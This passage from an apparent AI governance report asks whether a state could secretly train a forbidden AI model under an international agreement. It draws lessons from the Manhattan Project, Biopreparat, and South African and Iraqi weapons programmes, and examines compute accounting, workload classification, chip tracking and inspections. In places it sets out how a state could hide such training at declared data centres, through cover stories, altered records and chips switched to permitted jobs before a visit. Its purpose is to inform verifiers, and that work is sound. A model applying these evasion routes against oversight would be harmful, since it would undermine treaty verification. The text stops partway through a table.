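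A covert AI programme could face the same difficulty in a country whose legislature examines spending. At $35,000 a chip, the largest reference programme would need $35 billion for chips alone. Wellerstein puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The smallest programme would need about $350 million for chips, which a large defence budget could absorb more easily.

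In June 1943, under a system of voluntary press censorship, the Office of Censorship asked all American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects. Groves had feared that the request would do more harm than good. His worry was reasonable, because every newsroom in the country learned from it that the government had something to hide about atomic energy. Project staff also checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They let local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some news about the sites, since complete silence would have attracted more attention.

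Some stories still reached the press. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft service as saying that the facility near Oak Ridge was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

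The most serious case came in March 1944, when the Cleveland Press printed an article by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it in full. Raper named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, described the armed guards and guessed that 5,000 to 6,000 people lived there. He reported rumours of tremendous explosions and of a beam that could stop aircraft engines, but did not mention an atomic bomb.

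The military commander of Los Alamos blamed local gossip. Thousands of construction workers from the area had worked at the site, and the staff shopped in Santa Fe. A local man had told the commander that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some scientific project, but that people lost interest when they learned nothing more. Groves stopped a follow-up article in Time magazine and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

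The director of the Office of Censorship called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", the New York Times reported on 9 August 1945. But *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, from the History News Network, cites Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

### Loose talk and Soviet spies

From September 1943, the project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, according to the official history that FAS quotes. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most leaks came from carelessness, and some had nothing to do with the project. For example, investigators traced several Southern clergymen's sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

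Outsiders could also notice things without being told. The physicists at Princeton had instructions not to buy tickets to Albuquerque at their small local station, where a sudden group of travellers might look suspicious. Feynman bought his there anyway, assuming that everyone else would obey. The group had been sending crates of equipment to Albuquerque for weeks, and the clerk told Feynman that now he knew who they were for.

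The project nevertheless stayed secret from the public for about three years, from the army's takeover in the summer of 1942 until the government announced the bomb in August 1945. Germany and Japan heard rumours but never got a spy into the project. Soviet intelligence was much more successful. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, it learned of British and American discussions about a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the army set up its project. The information probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official.

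Secrecy itself gave the Soviet Union another clue. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly become scarce, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

The most valuable Soviet sources were inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, offered his services in late 1941 and later passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist, made contact in November 1944 and supplied information that supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three at Los Alamos knew the other two were spying.

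Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo also reported to the Soviets, from the Canadian part of the effort. Several other sources, including a physicist who moved to Hanford in October 1943, appear in Soviet records only under code names. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never identified him.

American investigators found Soviet contacts at the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and had the suspects dismissed or drafted into harmless posts. But they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). An internal history written in 1944 claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). A government can therefore believe for years that it has kept a secret that its rival already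 knows.

Compartmentalization probably limited what a source at Hanford or Oak Ridge could report, but it gave little protection at Los Alamos, where people had to share ideas. Even Greenglass, who was not a scientist, could report on implosion, the technique of using explosives to compress the bomb's core, because he worked on it. OSTI's history estimates that espionage sped up the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months.

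### The cost in speed and safety

Many scientists thought that compartmentalization slowed them down. Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, told Congress after the war that scientists could have known 18 months earlier how to produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, but the necessary facts were in different compartments. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy depressing. James Franck conceded that the army had been right to insist on secrecy but said it had wasted talent and time. But Groves believed that people worked more efficiently when they kept to their own task.

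By Feynman's account, his computing group used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would explode. Its members were young soldiers with engineering ability, and nobody had told them what their numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months when Feynman took over. Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the purpose of the work in a lecture. The soldiers then began to work at night without supervision and invented better methods. They solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier monthly rate.

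Feynman credited the lecture, but his account suggests other causes too. The previous leader had become so fascinated by the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, so a new manager would probably have helped anyway. The group also began to run two or three problems at once, using cards of different colours. If that doubled or tripled its output, everything else together accounts for a factor of about three to four and a half. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a gain in that range. Some of that gain must come from knowing the purpose, but the story doesn't show how much.

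Secrecy also nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge. The staff could not measure their uranium correctly from written instructions, so the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè went to help. He saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of uranium in water can start a deadly chain reaction. Feynman put that amount at less than a tenth of what a bomb needed, and perhaps a hundredth.

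Until Segrè's visit, the army had thought that Oak Ridge needed only a specification from Los Alamos, and it had not known enough physics to see what the specification left out. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to explain how to make the plant safe. A colonel wanted him to give the engineers rules without reasons, but relented when Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. After Feynman explained the reasons, the engineers redesigned the plant.

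### Which AI jobs could stay separate

The table applies the idea of interfaces to the main jobs in a covert training effort. The ratings are judgements based on what each job involves.

| Work | What the group needs from others | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, power and cooling | capacity, location and deadline | narrow |
| Server repairs | a list of faulty machines | narrow, but technicians see the chips and links |
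| Tasks for reinforcement learning | a format, and examples of what the model gets wrong | fairly narrow |
| Small design experiments | results from larger runs | fairly narrow until a large test |
| Data engineering | the amount and mix of data, and its effect on the model | medium |
| Training software and the main run | details of the model, data and cluster | wide |
| Post-training and evaluation | the model itself | wide |

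Jobs with narrow interfaces employ most of the workers but few of the people who would have to know about the training effort. In the other jobs, AI developers face a problem similar to the one at Oak Ridge. Engineers sometimes need to understand both the model and the machines to find a fault, as Meta's did with Llama 3. A programme that separated the two kinds of knowledge would take longer to find such a fault, and thousands of chips would meanwhile sit idle or produce bad results.

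There is little public detail about what AI laboratories already restrict internally. Access to a model's weights is the easiest thing to restrict. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories doesn't require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. The strictest protection could therefore apply only to small groups. That helps prevent theft but does little to keep a training programme secret, because an engineer who can't copy the weights still knows that somebody is training them.

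Techniques are harder to restrict than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based partly on a workshop with 20 experts, identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain techniques. A training method may exist in code, in documents and in its developers' heads at the same time. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation, and many must reach a wide group of engineers to be useful.

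Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of their defences and propose five levels of security. They think most frontier developers may already take many of the measures in the lower levels. The highest two could require isolated buildings, government vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, which would seriously reduce productivity. Their report is about protecting methods from thieves, but its argument applies even more strongly to a covert programme, because a person can reveal in one sentence that a government is training a forbidden model, and a verifier can use that information without any technical detail.

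The Manhattan Project also had an easier secret to keep. Hundreds of thousands of people knew that Oak Ridge and Hanford existed, but this did not matter much as long as they didn't know what the sites were for. The location of an undeclared AI cluster could by itself reveal the secret, so an article like Raper's, which named the place and its leading scientist but got the purpose wrong, could justify an inspection.

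### Wartime conditions and present ones

The project relied on loyalty more than on punishment. According to the official history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that every worker also signed a pledge of silence. A covert AI programme could not appeal to a war, and it would break its own government's public promise. Some staff might stay loyal because they believed rival states were cheating too. Others might object on principle, as most of the whistleblowers in the earlier case studies did. Most of the Soviet sources also acted out of conviction, and they usually volunteered.

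The staff of a covert AI project would have better ways to talk to outsiders than Manhattan Project workers had. Secure government buildings ban smartphones and fitness trackers, according to AI Frontiers. This makes it harder to photograph a server hall, but an employee can still go home and describe it to someone in another country. A government could censor its own newspapers, as the United States did, but not foreign ones. It also could not hide a large site from commercial satellites, although a small one might look like an ordinary warehouse.

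Job mobility is harder to judge. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. But an agreement that stopped most frontier research would eliminate many of the jobs they could leave for, and a covert programme might be one of the few places where they could continue their work. An authoritarian government could also forbid them to leave.

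Wellerstein thinks the Manhattan Project was also lucky, because there were many clues an enemy could have put together. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities quickly caught most of its spies. A verifier would have staff whose job is to put such clues together.

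## Cover stories, from Biopreparat to dual-use compute

Compartmentalization leaves people without an explanation for what they see, and some start guessing, as the residents of Santa Fe did about Los Alamos. A cover story gives them a false explanation. A technician who thinks he works in a vaccine factory won't wonder why it has tanks for growing bacteria. He can see much more of the site without becoming witting, so the programme can safely employ more people like him.

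But a cover story, unlike silence, gives outsiders something to check, such as whether a drug company makes drugs or a cloud provider has customers. A state that uses a cover story must either do some of the work it claims to do or stop people from looking closely.

### A pharmaceutical agency that made weapons

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and the convention took effect in March 1975. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated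 of its kind.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a secret edict established Biopreparat in 1971. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so the country also had civilian reasons to build new biology institutes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the scientist who did most to persuade the leadership, reportedly cared little about weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and money for his field. The institutes therefore had real scientific ambitions, which probably made the cover story easier to believe.

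According to NDU Press (2023), Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of scientists and engineers at its peak and had hundreds of facilities. The facility count looks too high. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, including those of the Ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, likewise describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

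Alibek was an army colonel, but he never wore his uniform to work. He carried two internal passports, the identity cards every Soviet citizen needed. One gave his military rank and the other described him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. Scientists who went to test weapons on an island in the Aral Sea couldn't tell their families where they were going or why.

### What the staff believed

Biopreparat had at least two cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends, according to University of Maryland slides (2013) on the 2012 book. The open legend was that an institute did civilian work. About 15% of its work was civilian, partly to give it something to tell the local population. The closed legend was that the institute also did secret research on defending the country against biological weapons. Only people with a special clearance, known as F, learned officially that the work's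 purpose was offensive. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, 30 of the 4,200 staff (0.7%) had this clearance.

The closed legend was useful because it explained much of what a scientist would see. Defensive research also requires dangerous microbes, protective suits and strict secrecy. The legend was also partly true, because the Soviet Union did develop vaccines and methods of detecting an attack, often in the same institutes that worked on weapons.

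The number of people with F clearance shows how many had been told the purpose, but others could work it out. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a very naive person could fail to understand what the work was for. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat scientists also learned military secrets from army colleagues, in the laboratory or while relaxing together. Alibek says he learned more from smoking breaks than from a month of memos.

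Some of the ignorance at headquarters, where nearly 150 people worked, was a pretence. KGB officers who brought Alibek secret papers waited for his secretary to leave the room because officially none of the secretaries knew what the agency did, which Alibek calls a fiction. His driver never showed any suspicion, but Alibek assumed that he had drawn his own conclusions from scraps of conversation. So the true share of Vector's staff who knew was probably well above 0.7%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

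Some who knew about the weapons may not have known that they were illegal. Scientists at the Ministry of Defence's own institutes had heard about the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat's scientists claim that nobody told them about it, which may be self-serving. But the government did make it hard to find out. When the convention took effect, Pravda reported the news but left out the convention's first two articles, which contain the central prohibitions.

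The KGB prepared a different story for people who had seen through the legends. All the weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where officers claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The officers offered no evidence, and some scientists found the briefings crude. But the claim gave the scientists a reason to keep quiet about work they might otherwise have objected to. Alibek and his colleagues thought of Biopreparat as their country's Manhattan Project.

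Secrecy was just as strict inside the government. Zilinskas says the programme's classification was higher than that of nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. In the early 1990s, researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners for a two-volume study of military strategy, and the words "biology" and "biological" don't appear in it. By 1990 only four people, including the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, are supposed to have known everything, though officials at the commission that oversaw weapons production presumably did too.

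### From an anthrax outbreak to an admission

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Zilinskas, the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. Several dozen people died. The Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat, but residents suspected a leak from the closed military compound. The army shut the plant and moved production to a Biopreparat site in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan.

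The American government suspected a weapons accident and made six or seven formal complaints under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the complaints were harming the convention and US-Soviet relations. From 1986 to 1988 a Soviet general, Piotr Burgasov, defended the official account in Geneva and in the United States. Leading American scientists also doubted that the outbreak had come from the military compound.

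The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, although Zilinskas gives March. British and American officials questioned Pasechnik for several months. In the spring of 1990, their governments formally but privately asked the Soviet Union to end the programme, because they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion.

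Biopreparat and the weapons-production commission drafted a denial. When Alibek delivered it to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true". Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew this too. But he and his foreign minister repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Western leaders and officials raised it with them as many as fifteen times by July 1991.

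In 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. The inspectors found cleaned-up laboratories, sterilised production equipment and officials who denied everything, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, which draws on a 1998 magazine article by Richard Preston.

The public learned of the programme only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that an offensive programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. Alibek left for the United States that autumn and gave officials what he describes as their first comprehensive picture of it. By then Western governments had known for more than two years that the programme existed. The secret lasted about 18 years from the founding edict to Pasechnik's defection, and at least two more until Yeltsin's admission.

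Alibek's evidence shows why a verifier should be careful even with an excellent source. He writes that in 1988 he helped plan to load anthrax onto SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States. According to the University of Maryland slides, this plan doesn't appear in records of his debriefings, and American intelligence doesn't believe such a weapon existed. Alibek was right about the programme as a whole, but a government that had built its case on the missiles would have struggled to defend it.

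### Why suspicion took ten years to confirm

American officials suspected a leak in Sverdlovsk soon after it happened, but for ten years they couldn't prove what the plant had been making. The Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect it. Britain's original draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Without the research ban, even a visitor who saw scientists working with anthrax would not necessarily have found a violation.

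The official explanation was also plausible, since people do catch anthrax from infected meat. To disprove it, investigators needed to know where the victims had been and how they had caught the disease, but the Soviet authorities controlled the city and the hospitals. Rumours could draw attention to the compound but couldn't establish the cause of the outbreak.

The Reagan administration may also have weakened the US case about Sverdlovsk by accusing the Soviet Union of using fungal toxins as weapons, in a dispute known as "yellow rain". According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet programme never produced those toxins. Anyone who doubted the toxin accusation had a reason to doubt the one about Sverdlovsk too.

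Pasechnik could fill the gaps in the rumours because he knew the purpose of the work and had run one of the sites. Alibek was even more senior. The public record contains no comparable disclosure from the tens of thousands of less informed employees, although Western intelligence files may contain some. The cover stories seem to have worked fairly well on junior staff, but they couldn't prevent disclosures by the people who had to run the programme.

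Even with their testimony, nearly all the public evidence comes from the civilian side of the programme. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger part itself, and that part was still unknown to outsiders when Zilinskas described it in the mid-2000s. Russia agreed in 1992 to open the military laboratories, but its negotiators then argued over definitions and demanded access to American laboratories abroad, and the talks ended in 1996. In 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg said that no outsider could tell whether the work had stopped.

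### Forbidden training at a declared data centre

AI data centres have lawful uses, just as pharmaceutical plants do. A state could declare a site for cloud services, inference or scientific computing and use some of its chips to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from hidden data centres. A verifier has to account for the computing at every known site and also check that there are no unknown sites.

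The cover story would take less effort than Biopreparat's, because most of the site's work would be what the state said it was. Most of the builders, guards and electricians could describe their jobs truthfully to an inspector without revealing anything about the forbidden run.

Schedulers, who decide which customer gets which chips and when, would see much more. They would know that someone had reserved thousands of chips for weeks, who had officially requested them and which other jobs had to wait. Network engineers would recognise the synchronised traffic of a training run. Neither group would necessarily know that the work was forbidden, but a scheduler could find a contradiction in a few minutes by comparing the reservation with the site's declaration.

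Finance staff would notice the cost. Olmo 3 prices its training at $2 per chip per hour. At that rate, 10,000 chips cost $48 million for 100 days, and 100,000 cost $480 million. A company would normally receive that much from a customer, or at least record why it had given up the income. The state can order a company it owns to ignore profit, but somebody still has to enter a reason in the accounts.

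Customers might notice a forbidden run if they couldn't get the chips they had expected, which depends on how much of the site the run takes. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, the smallest reference programme would use 1% of the chips, which few customers would miss. The middle programme would use 10%, enough to cause delays if the site was busy. The largest would use the whole site, so every customer would have to go elsewhere. Customers are useful witnesses because many are outside the programme's control, and some may live abroad.

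The research team would be as hard to deceive as one at a hidden site. Soviet scientists depended on newspapers that left out a treaty's important articles, but AI researchers could probably find the full text online.

### Checks on declared computing

A verifier can test the cover story through compute accounting, which requires a site to account for its chips' time. Scher and Thiergart explain that the site would record what its chips did and let the verifier check the entries. The verifier might rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. The site would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

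The accounts would have to be very accurate to reveal a small programme. A site with a million H100-equivalents supplies 365 million chip-days a year (one chip-day is one chip working for one day). The smallest reference programme needs one million chip-days, or about 0.3% of that total, while the middle programme needs 2.7% and the largest 27%. Accounts with an error of 1% could reveal the middle programme but not the smallest. A run that only just reached the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations would need less than 0.01%, so total chip time alone could not rule it out.

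Workload classification means using outside measurements, most obviously of power use and network traffic, to tell whether chips are training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead the verifier. They think it could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then match the measurements to known jobs.

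Seferis and Fist (2026) are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They point out that cloud providers already know which hardware each customer requests and for how long. Providers also measure network traffic and energy use and check who their customers are. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, so a central body could combine their reports and look for patterns that no single provider would notice. Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success if it made a violator take three years or more to train a model that would normally take at most 18 months.

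But Seferis and Fist mainly consider customers who try to mislead an honest provider, whereas Scher and Thiergart consider states. If the provider belongs to the state under suspicion, the state can alter the records before anyone else reads them. Neither judgement is based on a test against a real opponent. The records would still help a verifier, because schedulers, engineers and accountants each keep some of them for their own work. Inspectors could compare the records and question the people who made them, so more people would have to lie consistently to maintain a cover story.

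Some restrictions don't depend on honest records. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers to users but would make training across many groups very inefficient. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the customers' code. The restriction suits sites declared for inference better than those declared for science, because large scientific simulations often need fast links too.

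Inspectors can also count the chips, check that none leave the building and install cameras. Inspections reveal less when staff have had time to prepare, as in the 1991 visits. A training run would be easier to hide before a visit than a weapons laboratory, because the same chips can switch to a permitted job. Inspectors therefore need records of past activity that staff can't alter, such as measurements from sealed devices.

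Even so, the prospect of inspection can influence a state before inspectors arrive. In 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy Soviet biological weapons stockpiles because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The effect was limited, because the military delayed the destruction for years and continued its research. But the state had much less reason to destroy anything under the biological weapons convention alone, which had no inspections.

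### Hidden sites and declared sites

The table compares the two options for the middle reference programme, using the earlier estimates of builders and staff.

| | Hidden site | Declared site used covertly |
|---|---|---|
| New builders | 1,000 to 3,000 | none |
| Operating staff | 80 to 300, gathered for this site | existing staff, who know what normal work looks like |
| Inspectors | none until someone reports or finds the site | regular |
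| Outside users | none | possibly thousands |
| What the cover story must explain | what the building is for | what the chips were doing |
| What an informant must reveal | the location | which chips broke the rules, and when |

Most of the people who could accidentally expose a hidden site could not expose a covert effort at a declared one. A plumber's careless remark could reveal that a hidden site exists, but the verifier would already know about a declared site. A useful informant would have to come from a much smaller group, mostly researchers, cluster engineers, schedulers and managers. But the verifier would know where these people work and could ask to interview them.

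The choice also depends on the supply of untracked chips, which is barely enough for the largest hidden programme. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because there are few chip makers to watch. If tracking works, a state that wants to cheat will have to rely increasingly on declared sites, so checks on those sites will matter more.

Some large computers become known without being publicly announced. In 2021, supercomputing specialists reported that China had at least two exascale machines, which can perform 10^18 operations a second. China had not entered them in the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. But Chinese scientists used one of them, a new Sunway machine, for a simulation that won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in the field, and their published paper named the type of machine.

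Scientists who use a large computer usually want credit for their results, so a machine with many users is hard to keep secret from their colleagues. But no treaty banned the Chinese machines, and the scientists could describe their work without exposing a crime. Staff of a forbidden training programme would have much more to lose by publishing.

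## Headcount and time to exposure in other secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat employed far more people than a covert training effort would need. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is much closer in size. South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, and its officials have since talked fairly openly about the work.

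### South Africa's small programme

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme began in 1971 as secret research into nuclear explosives for mining and construction, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group. In 1974 the prime minister approved developing a limited nuclear explosive capability and building a test site. Armscor, the state arms company, took over the work around 1980, and by 1989 the country had six bombs. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that year, had them dismantled, and on 24 March 1993 he told parliament about them.

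Published headcounts for the South African programme differ a good deal. The Institute for Science and International Security gives about 100 people in the early 1980s and 300 in 1989. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) gives about 70 and 230 for the same dates, and about 400 people in total over 23 years. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993) records South Africa's own figures, given days after the announcement, of about 400 people at any one time and 1,000 in all. The Pretoria study counts only people who worked directly on explosives or weapons and leaves out, for example, the staff of the uranium enrichment company. This probably explains most of the difference.

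Of the 100 people in the programme in the early 1980s, only about 40 worked directly on weapons, and 20 of those built the devices. The rest were administrators and security staff. A team that trains a model from scratch with known methods would also need an estimated minimum of 40 people, and its support staff would likewise outnumber it.

The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reports that everyone who worked on South Africa's nuclear weapons project knew its purpose. Outside the project, only the head of state and a few ministers knew. De Klerk learned of the bombs in the early 1980s, when he became responsible for energy policy. Staff needed a top secret clearance, which was open only to native-born South Africans with no other citizenship. In the early 1970s a small team did some of the work at another state laboratory, and an Armscor official doubts that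 even the laboratory's managers knew what the team was doing.

The money was also easy to hide. The whole programme cost 700 to 800 million rand (about $250 million), less than 0.5% of the defence budget. The chips for the smallest reference programme would cost a similar amount, before adjusting for inflation.

Uranium enrichment was harder to keep secret. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and bombs need an unusually high share. South African scientists began working on it in a small warehouse in the middle of Pretoria. By 1970 so many organisations and people had heard of the project that the government decided it could no longer hide it. The government announced that it would build an enrichment plant, with the cover story that the plant's purpose was commercial.

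Tielman de Waal, the head of Armscor, said in 1993 that more than a thousand people had worked on the bombs and "not a single one said a word". He had reason to boast, and could have known only about people who talked openly. A year later, 16 former employees threatened to sell secrets to the highest bidder unless they received better redundancy terms, and Armscor obtained a court order to stop them. A University of Pretoria survey of former staff found that 71% of those who had lost their jobs were very dissatisfied, compared with 6% of those who had resigned. The programme's existence was public by 1994, so the 16 could have revealed only details. But a covert AI programme that laid off staff while it was still secret could create informants able to reveal that it existed.

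The University of Pretoria estimates that on average 70 people worked on the programme from 1971 to 1980, 150 from 1980 to 1989, and about 200 from 1989 to 1993. That comes to about 2,800 person-years. The official figure of 400 at any one time would give 8,800 over the same period, but it probably includes people who worked on the programme without knowing its purpose. Neither total includes the years in which former staff kept the secret.

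### Sixteen years of suspicion

Foreign governments suspected South Africa of running a secret weapons programme long before there was public proof. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval commander who spied for the Soviet Union, later said a Russian had told him that Soviet and American officials discussed the programme in 1976. If they did, the first lead may have come from a spy, perhaps Gerhardt himself.

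The first well-documented lead was the test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert in the summer of 1977. Soviet intelligence noticed it and alerted the United States in early August, and American intelligence soon confirmed it. The University of Pretoria credits both countries' surveillance satellites. On 28 August the Washington Post quoted an American official who was 99% certain that the site was for an atomic test. Western governments warned South Africa not to go ahead, and the head of the nuclear explosives programme closed the site.

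The foreign governments were right that South Africa had a weapons programme but seem to have overestimated its progress. South African officials say they had planned only a rehearsal with a dummy core, because the enrichment plant had not yet produced enough uranium for a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security considers this plausible.

South Africa completed all six of its bombs after the satellites had found the test site, since it did not have enough highly enriched uranium for its first device until the second half of 1979. It could abandon the site because its laboratories and enrichment plant were elsewhere. A covert AI programme might also continue if a verifier found one building but not the chips, or the chips but not the people.

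Proof took much longer. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, in July 1991, after it had dismantled its bombs. It had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA's inspectors, but not its past weapons work. The inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme because the declaration included a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Western intelligence had also told them about a building where the first device had been tested, and they asked to see it.

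The IAEA had to keep its suspicions confidential, but news of the inspections leaked almost at once and the press reported the uranium stock. In late 1992 the African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, began pressing the government for the truth. South African History Online says the government had at first hoped never to admit to the programme and had destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about it. De Klerk acknowledged that the accusations had begun to look like a campaign.

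It is unclear how much other governments knew by then. The British prime minister told Parliament that he had learned of the six bombs from de Klerk's speech, according to *South Africa* in Hansard, the official record of debates, though he might have said that to protect a source. The CIA's *South Africa*, a report on the speech, assumed that de Klerk wanted to resolve "lingering questions" about the programme.

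Israel's government may have known more. The Mail & Guardian's *FW de Klerk's three lies* (1994) reported that transcripts from the secret trial of a South African brigadier confirmed nuclear weapons collaboration with Israel, which de Klerk had denied. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Israel probably gave no significant help with designing the bombs. A government that helps with a secret programme has its own reasons to keep quiet, so buying chips or expertise from an ally may increase the number of people who know about a covert training effort without adding many who would tell a verifier.

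### Iraq and the limits of inspection

Iraq hid an extensive nuclear programme that inspectors largely missed until 1991, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites, but it did the forbidden work at other sites. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in this way, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

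Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the country had lost the Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council had given them powers far beyond the usual ones. Before then, the number of people who knew about the programme can't have mattered much to the inspectors, since they had little authority to act on an informant's tip. They could in principle demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but they rarely did because member states expected them to have credible evidence of a violation first.

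This gap came from how states designed the system. Experts whom Baker cites believe the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret sites. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same rules without the IAEA noticing.

After Iraq, states negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which many NPT members have since adopted. It gives inspectors access to almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for equally fast access, but its inspections require the Executive Council's consent, so they could be as hard to use as the IAEA's old special inspections.

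Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under inspection. States that cheated built hidden sites instead, which suggests that they took the inspections seriously. A state cheating on an AI agreement might not be able to build a hidden site if the verifier tracked chips well.

### What gave the first lead

The table compares the three programmes for which there are reasonable headcounts. Suspicion means a foreign government had some evidence of the programme, and proof means it had conclusive evidence.

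| | Manhattan Project | Biopreparat | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1942 | 1971 | 1971 |
| People employed | about 129,000 at the peak | tens of thousands at the peak | 70 to 400 at a time |
| People told the purpose | perhaps the low thousands | 0.7% of staff at one institute | most of the weapons staff |
| First foreign suspicion | 1941 | 1979 | 1976 or 1977 |
| Source of the suspicion | a spy | an accident | satellite images, perhaps also a spy |
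| Foreign proof | during the war, from spies | 1989, from a defector | none known before 1993 |
| Public exposure | 1945, by announcement | 1992, by admission | 1993, by announcement |

In all three cases, the government that had kept the secret confirmed it publicly, years after a foreign government had suspected something. The gap ranged from about four years for the Manhattan Project to about 16 for South Africa.

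Baker's review, the main source for the next table, covers more countries but deals with sites rather than how many people worked at them. The row on India comes from *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of how well American, British and West German intelligence judged the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes.

| Country | What outsiders had missed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
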